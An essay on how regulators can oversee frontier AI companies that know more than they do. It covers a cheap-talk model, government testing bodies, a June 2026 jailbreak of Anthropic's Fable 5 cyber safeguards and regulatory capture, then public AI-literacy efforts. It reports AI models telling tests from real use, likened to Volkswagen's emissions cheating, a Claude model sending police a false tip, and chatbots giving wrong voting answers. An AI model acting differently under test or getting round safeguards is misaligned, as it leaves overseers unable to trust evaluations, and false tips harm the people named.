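- **Regulators** need the private facts themselves: which models a company uses internally, which safeguards have failed, what accidents have happened and how hard the company looked for them. They need enough technical skill to notice when a company's tests have stopped measuring anything useful.

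## Can a regulator judge an industry that knows more than it does?

A regulator can ask a company for private information, but the company knows that its answer will affect the rules it has to follow. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how informative such an answer can be when nobody can check it. In the paper's model, a well-informed party sends a message to a less informed one, who then makes a decision that affects both.

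Suppose a regulator must choose how loose to make an AI safety rule, from 0 (very strict) to 1 (very loose). The loosest safe rule is at some point on this scale. An AI company knows where that point is, but the regulator considers every point equally likely. The regulator wants to set the rule at that point, and the company wants it looser by an amount b, which both know. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1.

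### What a biased report is worth

With no information, the regulator does best to choose 0.5. The average squared distance from the middle of a range is one-twelfth of the square of the range's length, so the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now let b be 0.1. The regulator can't believe an exact number, because a company whose number is 0.4 would then report 0.5. If the regulator subtracted 0.1 from every report, the company would add 0.2. But the company can credibly say something vaguer, such as whether its number is above or below a cutoff, c. The regulator then sets the rule in the middle of the range the company reports, which is c/2 for "below" and (1 + c)/2 for "above".

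The company will be honest only if it would find the two possible rules equally good when its number is exactly at the cutoff, c. With that number it wants a rule of c + 0.1, so c + 0.1 must lie halfway between the two rules, at (1 + 2c)/4. This makes c equal to 0.3.

The regulator therefore sets the rule at 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose number is 0.2 wants a rule of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says it is below the cutoff. A company whose number is 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says it is above. The number falls in the lower range 30 per cent of the time, with an average loss of 0.3²/12, and in the upper range 70 per cent of the time, with an average loss of 0.7²/12, so the expected loss is about 0.031.

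For any b, the same steps put the cutoff at 0.5 − 2b. When b reaches 0.25, the cutoff reaches zero and there is no lower range left. The company would always say "above", and the regulator would learn nothing. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that reports of this kind are possible, but confirmed the result.)

If the regulator has a crude test of its own that shows only whether the number is in the lower or upper half of the scale, it sets the rule at 0.25 or 0.75. The expected loss is then 0.5²/12, or about 0.021, which is lower than the loss from relying on the company's report.

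The company's report can still add information. The company knows its number, so it knows which half the test will show, and its report can only divide that half further. In a range of length 0.5, the cutoff is 0.25 − 2b above the bottom, or 0.05 when b is 0.1. The halves therefore split at 0.05 and 0.55, each into a piece 0.05 long and a piece 0.45 long. The expected loss is 2 × (0.05³ + 0.45³)/12, or about 0.015.

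| What the regulator has, if b is 0.1 | Rules it might set | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.083 |
| The company's report | 0.15 or 0.65 | 0.031 |
| Its own crude test | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.021 |
| The test and the report | 0.025, 0.275, 0.525 or 0.775 | 0.015 |

The company's expected loss is 0.01 higher than the regulator's in every row, so both gain equally from the test. A company with this small a bias should want a regulator that can check some things for itself.

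The model also implies that a regulator can do better by letting the company write the rule, a possibility the economist Wouter Dessein explored in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). The rule would always be 0.1 too loose, but the loss would be only 0.01, which is better than anything in the table. This depends on the company wanting nearly the same thing as the public. If b were 0.3, letting the company decide would lead to a loss of 0.09, which is worse than guessing, while the loss from using the crude test alone would still be 0.021. Self-regulation therefore works well only if b is small, and a real regulator doesn't know b.

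### What the model leaves out

The company in the model can't prove anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a line of research, begun by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which a company can withhold information but can't lie about it. If that company stays silent about a test result, the regulator will suspect that the result is bad. But the regulator can infer this only if it knows that the company has a result. Anthropic didn't know for 72 days that Claude had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, so a regulator could have inferred nothing from its silence during that time.

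The model also assumes that the company knows the right answer, but nobody knows the answers to some of the most important questions about frontier AI. It includes only one company, whereas a real regulator can ask a rival. And it treats a rule that is too strict as just as bad as one that is too loose by the same amount. If a loose rule could lead to a catastrophe, the regulator should lean towards strictness, and the company's report would matter less to its choice.

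The model's biggest omissions concern the regulator. In the model, the regulator wants what is best for the public and can set any rule, but most government AI bodies can't set rules.

### What governments have to test with

The American body for testing frontier AI is part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, 40 employees would use up the whole budget, leaving nothing for computers.

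CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of its parent agency has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

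Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently taken informal charge of the centre's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior officials would move there altogether. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

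American companies cooperate with the centre voluntarily. A presidential order in June set up government checks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation is voluntary, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). In September the president asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but did not explain how the government would check their compliance. A House committee has advanced a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

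Voluntary access can still lead to serious testing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before release.

The UK institute has no more legal power over companies than the American centre, but it has much more money, about $80 million a year if the Associated Press's ratio is right. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs paying between about £65,000 and £145,000. The ordinary American civil service scale stopped at roughly $195,000 that year, while frontier companies advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. Some people will take a pay cut to work in government, though probably fewer will stay for ten years.

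The European Union's AI Office is in the opposite position. It had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on promoting AI or on other parts of the law rather than on frontier models. It advertised some of its first technical posts with pay starting at around €4,000 a month before allowances. But the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, which the office belongs to, strong powers that took effect in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a company, test its model, order it to withdraw the model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

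| | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the Commission's |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | The Commission can demand it |
| Power to withdraw a model | None | None | The Commission can order it |

In the model's terms, the British have a fairly good test but can't set the rule. The Europeans can enforce a rule but may lack the staff to test every important AI model well. The Americans are short of both money and power.

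A government body that can't afford to write its own tests may get them from industry. In October a company called Scale, which supplies AI developers with training data, published a test called DualChem through a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the test is meant to help government agencies judge how risky AI models are in chemistry. Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. A company with Scale's experience may write a better test than civil servants would. But the government needs chemists and AI specialists who can tell whether the test is good. Without them, it is relying on Scale's word instead of a model developer's.

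### What Congress lost in 1995

Congress used to have its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. In its last years, the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of around $22 million (roughly $45 million in today's money), more than four times what CAISI gets. It produced some 750 studies in all, on subjects from acid rain to computer security. Its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and its reports usually set out what each option would cost and achieve instead of recommending one.

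The most useful work of Congress's Office of Technology Assessment sometimes annoyed the people who knew most about a subject. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, wrote a paper for the office on President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. He concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base national policy on. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office had outside experts review it and let it stand. Members of Congress couldn't have checked the physics themselves, but they had advice from someone who had seen the classified evidence and did not work for the programme.

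A new Republican majority closed the office in 1995 to show that Congress would cut its own spending. The House also cut its committee staff by about a third. Critics had complained that the office's reports often took more than a year and repeated what other bodies could provide.

Several organisations now do parts of its job. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, mostly from existing research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019. The team publishes assessments of new technologies and has grown to more than 100 people. Fellowship programmes place scientists and engineers in congressional offices, but most leave after a year or so.

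Reopening the old office wouldn't be enough, because a study that took 18 months would describe AI models that companies had already replaced. Congress would do better with a small permanent staff who could read a company's risk report within a week and explain which claims had evidence behind them. The staff would also need a legal right to see what companies left out of those reports, since expertise alone wouldn't tell them about unpublished test results.

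### What officials knew in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government had to judge a frontier model quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, with safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around such safeguards, and told Anthropic.

Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. This account comes from *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which is based on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved.

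On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw its models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. That afternoon the department forbade foreign nationals anywhere from using Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5 without government approval. The ban applied even to some of Anthropic's own employees, and the company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

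Officials had a single finding from one company about one way around the safeguards. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that the officials considered this "proof" of a security problem. Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

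Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the finding down, but anyone with access to GPT-5.5 could have checked the company's claim about that model, probably within a day. Anthropic had already said at the launch that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so officials needed to know whether this one gave an attacker anything that other models didn't, and they couldn't learn that from Amazon's report alone.

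Jassy was a fairly credible source by the standards of the previous section, because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the accusation. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, but the order covered only Anthropic's.

Herrera and Nolan describe frantic calls between Anthropic and the White House, but they mention no test by the government's own AI centre before the order. The centre became involved later. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The Commerce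 Department lifted the controls on 30 June. DW, a German broadcaster, reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks proactively.

Officials may also have known things that Anthropic didn't. Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) reports that the White House acted partly because it suspected a group linked to China had got access to Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over access by a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The National Security Agency had pressed for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

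Outsiders can't judge that evidence, and neither could Anthropic, since the order didn't explain the government's security concern in detail. This may be an unusual case in which the government knew more than the company. But if the government was mainly worried about Chinese access to Mythos, fixing a jailbreak in Fable 5 would not have resolved that concern.

The administration blamed Anthropic. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem and that officials had issued the order reluctantly (Fortune, 2026). An unnamed senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. If so, they were asking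 for something that no AI company knows how to build, and they eventually accepted less.

Acting before all the facts are known can be sensible when the possible harm is much greater than the disruption a pause would cause. Here the pause left Anthropic's customers without the models for 18 days. But officials had learnt about the jailbreak by chance, from a man who had called about something else. They also had to use a law written for exports, and a legal researcher told Herrera and Nolan that this put the order on "very shaky legal ground". A regulator with its own testers and a clear power to suspend a model could have asked Amazon for the details and tried the same technique on rival models before deciding.

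### How an industry can capture its regulator

Even a regulator with enough money and power could end up serving the companies it oversees at the public's expense. This is called regulatory capture, and it can happen without bribery.

In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014), the political scientist Nolan McCarty describes one way an industry's complexity can give it influence over its regulators. When an industry is very complicated, officials have to learn about it largely from the companies, and the people who understand it well enough to regulate it have often trained or worked there. The more complicated the subject, the harder it is for officials to form a policy that doesn't follow the industry's wishes. Legislators who foresee this may decide it is better not to regulate at all, which also gives the industry much of what it wants.

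James Kwak, a law professor, argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. Before the 2008 crisis, many American financial regulators shared the bankers' belief that new financial products made markets safer. Something similar could happen with AI, because many government testers used to work at AI companies or studied with people who now do. Kwak admits that this kind of capture is hard to prove, since a regulator who agrees with a company may have been persuaded by a good argument.

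The hope of a job at an AI company might also lead officials to favour that company while they are still in government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American AI centre, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025, though that isn't evidence that she had favoured the company.

Studies of other agencies disagree about how much this matters. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that government lawyers who later joined firms defending companies had, on the whole, been tougher in court than their colleagues. Toughness may be a good way for lawyers to show future employers their skill. Neither study is much evidence about AI testers, whose future employers may want someone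 careful, someone friendly or both.

OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024, and Anthropic spent about $700,000. Election spending is much larger. In 2025, OpenAI's president and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI laws and started with more than $100 million. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. So the companies don't all want the same rules, and legislators can learn something from their arguments.

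The best-known study of regulatory capture in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Each channel of influence came up in the following number of interviews.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Influencing which problems get on the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
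| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials get | 9 |
| Officials' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influencing the media | 7 |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. They mentioned influence over the agenda more often than control of information, which suggests that giving regulators better data would not be enough. Regulators might use the data to answer questions the companies had chosen. But these are the opinions of 17 people, and the number who mentioned a channel of influence doesn't show how well it works. The study didn't set out to measure whether the industry had changed any particular law.

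People also use the word "capture" for opposite complaints. When Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", he meant that it wanted strict rules. People who make this argument usually say that large companies can afford to comply with such rules and small rivals can't. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that were too weak. Both complaints could be right about different laws. Asking what a particular law would require, and of whom, is more useful than asking whether a company supports "regulation".

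### The leaked bill and the promise of self-policing

In October 2026, Politico published a leaked, confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The leaked bill would not have required a licence for people who evaluated AI models, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that the part on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

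Anthropic would understandably want a court involved after the events of June, when it said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process based on technical facts. A court would provide such a process. But the bill put the burden of proof on the government, which usually knows much less about a model than its developer does. Amazon's jailbreak would almost certainly not have counted as an imminent catastrophe, and a real danger that officials only half understood probably wouldn't have either.

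Companies often draft bills, and legislators can use the technical knowledge in a draft without accepting every clause, so none of this shows that Anthropic has captured Congress. But the draft is good evidence of what the company wanted, and in the Crawford–Sobel model a regulator has to know that before it can interpret anything else the company says. Legislators who read the draft privately might not have noticed its weak points. Once it was public, people with other interests pointed them out, and Anthropic promised to change at least one.

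The White House has gone further towards letting the industry set its own rules. President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" the week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its job is to carry out the administration's voluntary pact with six frontier developers. Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders create their own body to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

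American stockbrokers have a body like this, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. It makes rules for its members, inspects them and can expel them, and people from the industry help to run it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair, approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. A similar body for AI would have plenty of expertise and might write good rules quickly. But without a government agency able to check and overrule it, the public would be relying on the companies' interests being close to its own.

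### How other regulators manage with less knowledge

Most regulators know less than the companies they regulate. A drug company knows more about its new drug than the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, and a carmaker knows more about its engine than any official. Yet people in rich countries mostly trust their medicines and cars, with good reason.

Drug regulators can judge companies that know more than they do, partly because the company has to provide the evidence. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Like most doctors, Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, did not know that it caused severe birth defects. But she could see that the evidence for its safety was poor, so she kept asking for more, despite pressure from the company. By the time doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to thousands of injured babies, the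 FDA still hadn't approved it. Kelsey could hold the drug back without knowing more than the company, because she only had to recognise a weak application and the law let her delay it.

Regulators can also test results without understanding everything that produces them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside and publishes the results. An official can use these tests to compare two cars without being able to design either. Similarly, government testers could measure how often an AI model helps with a cyberattack without knowing how its developer trained it.

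But a company can design its product for the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised when they were undergoing an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only then. American regulators missed this for years. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed something wrong in 2014 after putting portable equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where one model emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Some AI models can also tell a test from real use, and they may do so without anyone having intended it. AI regulators therefore need evidence of how models behave in ordinary use as well as in tests. (How outsiders might get that evidence is a question about disclosure and access.)

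The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator leaves too much of the checking to the company. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Boeing did not properly inform the agency about changes to a flight-control system that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Aviation was already one of the best-regulated industries, with decades of experience and well-understood physics.

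Comparisons with these industries are only partly encouraging. The FDA has thousands of staff, and a drug stays the same from its trials to the pharmacy. An AI company may change its model every few months, and scientists don't yet agree on which tests would show that a model is safe. The company may also use the model internally for months before applying to sell it, so a regulator that checks only products could act too late.

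Still, two of the methods could work for AI without closing the knowledge gap. A law could make developers show that a model is safe enough before they release it or use it widely in their own work, so that missing evidence would count against the company rather than the regulator. Even crude government tests could help a lot, judging by the 0.021 in the Crawford–Sobel example, if officials choose the tests themselves and can act on the results. The leaked bill would have put the burden of proof on the regulator, and the US centre can't yet act on what it finds.

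## What has narrowed knowledge gaps among citizens?

A law can't make adults learn about AI the way it can make a company give evidence to a regulator. Governments, broadcasters and universities have tried for decades to teach the public about other subjects, and most of their efforts taught some people something. Narrowing a knowledge gap is harder, because the people who knew least have to learn more than the people who knew most, and remember what they learned.

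A group's average gain depends on what share of its members a measure reaches and how much each of them learns. Suppose an educational television series adds 10 points to the test score of any child who watches it regularly. If 60 per cent of well-off children watch but only 40 per cent of poor children do, the groups' averages rise by 6 and 4 points. The gap grows by 2 points even though rich and poor viewers learnt equally well. Each poor viewer would have to gain 15 points to keep the gap from growing.

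### Sesame Street

Sesame Street first aired in the United States in November 1969. It was for all preschool children, but its makers particularly wanted to help poor children, who tended to start school knowing less. According to *From Sesame Street to Prime Time School Television* (2017), preparing and making the first season cost about $8 million, more than anyone had spent on an educational series. The producers took advice from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large testing organisation, and focused on skills that were easy to measure, such as recognising letters, numbers and shapes.

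ETS also evaluated the results. Ball and Bogatz (1970), in *The First Year of Sesame Street*, tested 1,124 children before the season and 943 of them again afterwards. ETS had encouraged randomly chosen families to watch and planned to compare their children with the rest. But the series was so popular that many of the other children watched it too, which ruined the comparison.

The evaluators could still compare children who watched a lot with children who watched a little. Among poor children, Time's *Sesame Street Report Card* reported gains in general knowledge of 9 per cent for those who watched infrequently, 15 per cent for those who saw two or three programmes a week, and 19 per cent for those who saw four or five. This doesn't prove that watching caused the difference, because parents who turned on Sesame Street more often may also have read to their children more.

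For the second season, ETS chose two cities where most poor families couldn't receive the programme. It gave randomly chosen families cable television in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, or converters for their old sets in Los Angeles, and encouraged their children to watch. Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, report that these children's scores on a standard vocabulary test rose by 1.7 points over the year, while the other children's fell by 3.7. The difference of 5.4 points is about a third of a standard deviation, which they equate to roughly an extra year of learning. The trial showed that poor children could learn a good deal from the programme, but because it included only poor families, it couldn't show whether the gap between them and everyone else was narrowing.

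*Sesame Street Revisited*, by Cook, Appleton and colleagues, reanalysed the ETS data in 1975. It objected that the evaluators had not separated the effect of the programme from the effect of encouraging families to watch it. According to *Measuring and debating effectiveness*, Buckingham's history of the dispute, Cook's team found that children who were not encouraged to watch gained only in recognising letters and numbers and in understanding how things relate to each other, and even those gains were very small or could have been due to chance. Audience ratings also suggested that better-off children watched more. Cook's team concluded that Sesame Street was "probably increasing achievement gaps in those domains where it effectively teaches".

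The reported widening was modest and depended on ratings less reliable than the ETS data. In surveys of poor black and Puerto Rican neighbourhoods in the 1970s, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the available audience watched regularly. But the surveys covered only poor areas, so they don't show whether children elsewhere watched even more.

The producers had publicised a more flattering comparison, in which poor children who watched often had learnt more than better-off children who watched seldom. A brochure cited this as evidence that television could reduce the gap. The comparison would favour the poor children even if better-off children watched more on average and pulled further ahead. When Cook's team pointed out such problems, the evaluators replied that closing the gap had never been a goal, but Buckingham found that goal in many of the producers' documents. Joan Ganz Cooney,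 who had first proposed the series, said in 1998 that both groups had improved, "but we couldn't close the gap because everyone was running faster".

Cook's team thought the problem went beyond one television series. Anything open to everyone will probably attract people who are already ahead, while a programme only for poor children may stigmatise them. Policymakers then have to decide whether raising everyone's knowledge is worth a wider gap. For overseeing AI it often would be, because a voter who learns that an AI company tests its own models is better equipped than before, even if a neighbour with a degree has learnt more.

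### Did the gains last?

Kearney and Levine studied the effects of Sesame Street on a whole generation by comparing counties that received it clearly in 1969 with counties that barely did. Reception depended mostly on the type of channel and the distance to the transmitter, which had nothing to do with how much parents cared about education. About 83 per cent of households in counties with strong reception could get the programme, compared with 55 per cent in the others. They used the 1980 census to check whether children were in the right school grade for their age, and compared those who had been under school age in 1969 with those who had been too old to benefit.

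Moving from weak to strong reception raised the share of children in the right grade by about 3.2 percentage points. About 20 per cent of the whole sample had fallen behind, so this is a drop of about 16 per cent in the number behind. In a county where two-thirds of adults had not finished high school, the estimated improvement was about 5.8 points.

This is the best evidence that Sesame Street narrowed a gap, but it concerns poor counties rather than poor children, and the better-off children in those counties might have gained most. The estimate also assumes that poor counties had no other reason to improve at that time, though Kearney and Levine think such a coincidence is unlikely. The abstract of their 2019 version, *Early Childhood Education by Television*, names boys as the main beneficiaries and doesn't mention poor areas.

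The gains lasted into the school years, but it is unclear whether they lasted longer. Children with better reception were no more likely to finish high school. As adults they may have earned about 0.9 per cent more, roughly what one would expect from their early progress, but the estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

Cook's team and the census study could both be right, because they measured different things. Every child can learn more letters, so better-off children could stay ahead on the ETS tests. But a child who is already in the right grade can't improve on that measure, and poorer areas had more room to improve because more of their children were at risk of falling behind. This ceiling effect is welcome, since the programme's makers wanted to keep children from falling behind.

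A later study suggests that poor children don't learn less than better-off children when they see the same programmes. Sesame Street once ran an eighteen-week story about a worm's trip to the moon. According to the Encyclopedia.com article *Sesame Street*, children at a preschool for low-income families knew less about space before watching than children at a middle-income one, and gained the most afterwards. If Sesame Street did widen the gap in the 1970s, the most likely reason is that some children watched more of it than others.

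Sesame Street's success would be hard to repeat. Partly because of it, Congress paid for about thirty educational series in the 1970s, but it capped funding at $300,000 each, and most soon failed. Kearney said in the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019) that no programme today could expect to reach nearly 90 per cent of the children in some poor neighbourhoods, as Sesame Street did. A series about AI for adults would also have to compete with everything else on their phones.

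### Public broadcasting and a campaign about heart disease

A public broadcaster might reach less informed adults by putting news between the programmes they tuned in to watch. Curran, Iyengar and colleagues (2009), in *Media System, Public Knowledge and Democracy*, compared news coverage and public knowledge in Denmark and Finland (strong public television), Britain (a mixed system) and the United States (mostly commercial television). Public television carried more public affairs and international news, and people in countries that relied on it knew more about these subjects. For example, about 62 per cent of Americans couldn't identify the Kyoto accords as a treaty on climate change, compared with about 20 per cent of Danes and Finns.

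The knowledge gap between advantaged and disadvantaged people was also smaller where public broadcasting was strong. But Curran and colleagues thought that wider features of a society mattered more than how it organised its media. The Columbia Journalism Review also doubted that television alone explained the American results, and pointed to differences in culture and educational opportunities. Denmark and Finland have more equal incomes and schools than the United States, so their knowledge gaps might be smaller whatever their citizens watched. A comparison of four countries at one time can't show what would happen if one of them changed its broadcasting.

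Ettema and colleagues found that education no longer predicted knowledge after a heart-disease campaign. This is evidence of change over time, but it comes only from the community that had the campaign, so it doesn't rule out other causes, such as national news about heart disease.

A larger programme in Minnesota gave three communities five or six years of media coverage, community activities and direct teaching, and matched each with a similar community that had no programme. Risk factors for heart disease were already declining strongly, and the programme's overall effects were modest. A before-and-after study without the comparison communities might have greatly overstated those effects.

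Changing what people do is also harder than changing what they know. *How Health Campaigns Promote Disparities* (2019) cites a review of earlier meta-analyses, which found that campaigns changed behaviour by about 5 percentage points on average. If 60 per cent of people already exercise, a typical campaign raises that to 65 per cent, and seven in eight of those who didn't exercise before still don't. If the few who change are mostly educated, a campaign can improve average behaviour and still widen the gap.

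People can act on health advice themselves, but someone who learns that an AI company's safety tests no longer work can do little about it alone. An AI campaign would probably hold people's attention better if it gave them a way to use what they learned, such as questions to ask candidates before an election.

### Do courses help those who need them?

Teaching media literacy, the ability to analyse and judge what the media present, works on average. *Media Literacy Interventions* (Jeong, Cho and Hwang, 2012) pooled 51 programmes and found an average improvement of 0.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant would do better than about 64 per cent of people who were not taught. Programmes with more sessions had larger effects. In 2025, HyunYi Cho and others updated this work in the journal *Human Communication Research* with a review of 40 years of research.

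RobbGrieco has proposed ways of testing whether media literacy changes knowledge gaps. Such a test would have to compare the gains of more and less advantaged students, because an average doesn't show which students gained. The best argument for teaching media literacy in schools is that compulsory lessons reach every student in the class. But most voters left school long ago, and adult courses reach only the people who choose to take them.

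The best-known AI course for the general public is Elements of AI, which the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in 2018. It is free and online, and needs no programming. Its makers first hoped to teach 1 per cent of Finns, or about 55,000 people, and more than a million people around the world have since signed up. About 40 per cent of the students are women, a high share for a computing course. But these figures don't show how many students had little schooling, how many finished or what they learnt.

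Other free online courses give reason to worry about that. In *Democratizing Education?* (2015), John Hansen and Justin Reich studied 68 courses from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. American participants tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American, and among those who registered, people with more social and economic advantages were more likely to earn a certificate. Elements of AI is easier than most of those courses and may attract a broader group, but to show that it narrows a gap, its makers would need test scores from before and after the course, broken down by participants' education.

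Governments are now promising AI education on a larger scale. In February 2026 the US Department of Labor issued a framework for teaching AI literacy to workers. It is guidance for course designers, so it has no students whose progress could be measured. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, compared it with frameworks from Penn State University and UNESCO and a joint one from the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that all four taught people to use AI carefully, but none seriously covered taking part in decisions about it.

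Lund and Teel suspect that this is because the institutions that write AI courses often also build AI, though that doesn't really describe UNESCO or the Labor Department. A simpler explanation is that employers want workers who can use the tools. Either way, a person could get top marks in such a course and still not know what a frontier AI company must tell its regulator.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, that the staff who deal with those systems understand them well enough. The strictness of this duty was at issue in the 2026 amendments to the Act, after the European Commission proposed reducing it to official encouragement. But even a strict duty favours people who use AI at work, who in the United States, at least, are more often graduates. It could therefore make offices safer but widen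 the knowledge gap between graduates and others.

Canada promised free AI training for everyone in a national strategy published in June 2026. Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, tried to predict how adults with different skills would react. They had a language model simulate 3,200 adults, each modelled on a real respondent to an international skills survey, and rate 20 of the strategy's policies. Almost all the simulated adults supported the policies, but the benefits they expected depended heavily on their experience with technology.

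| Simulated adults' use of digital technology | Share of ratings that expected some personal benefit |
|---|---|
| Higher | 63% |
| Lower | 47% |
| Had never used a digital device | 12% |

In the table, a rating in the upper half of the scale counts as expecting some benefit. These numbers are a language model's guesses about people, and Das and colleagues say they aren't estimates of public opinion. But the guesses are plausible, and Canada could test them by recording the education of everyone who signs up for the course and checking what they know six months after it ends.

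None of these AI programmes seems to have published before-and-after test results by education. They may be helping, but nobody can yet say whom.

### Chatbots as explainers

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in which 2,858 people in Britain researched political issues, some by asking a chatbot and others by searching the internet. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, and they improved by about the same amount. This held across different issues, models and chatbot instructions.

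That is encouraging, because many people expected chatbots to misinform voters. But chatbots did no better than a search engine, and the trials assigned people to ask about politics, which they would have to think of doing themselves at home. In a separate survey, Luettgau and colleagues found that 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election.

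NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported that researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting before the US midterm elections. In October, 14 per cent of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

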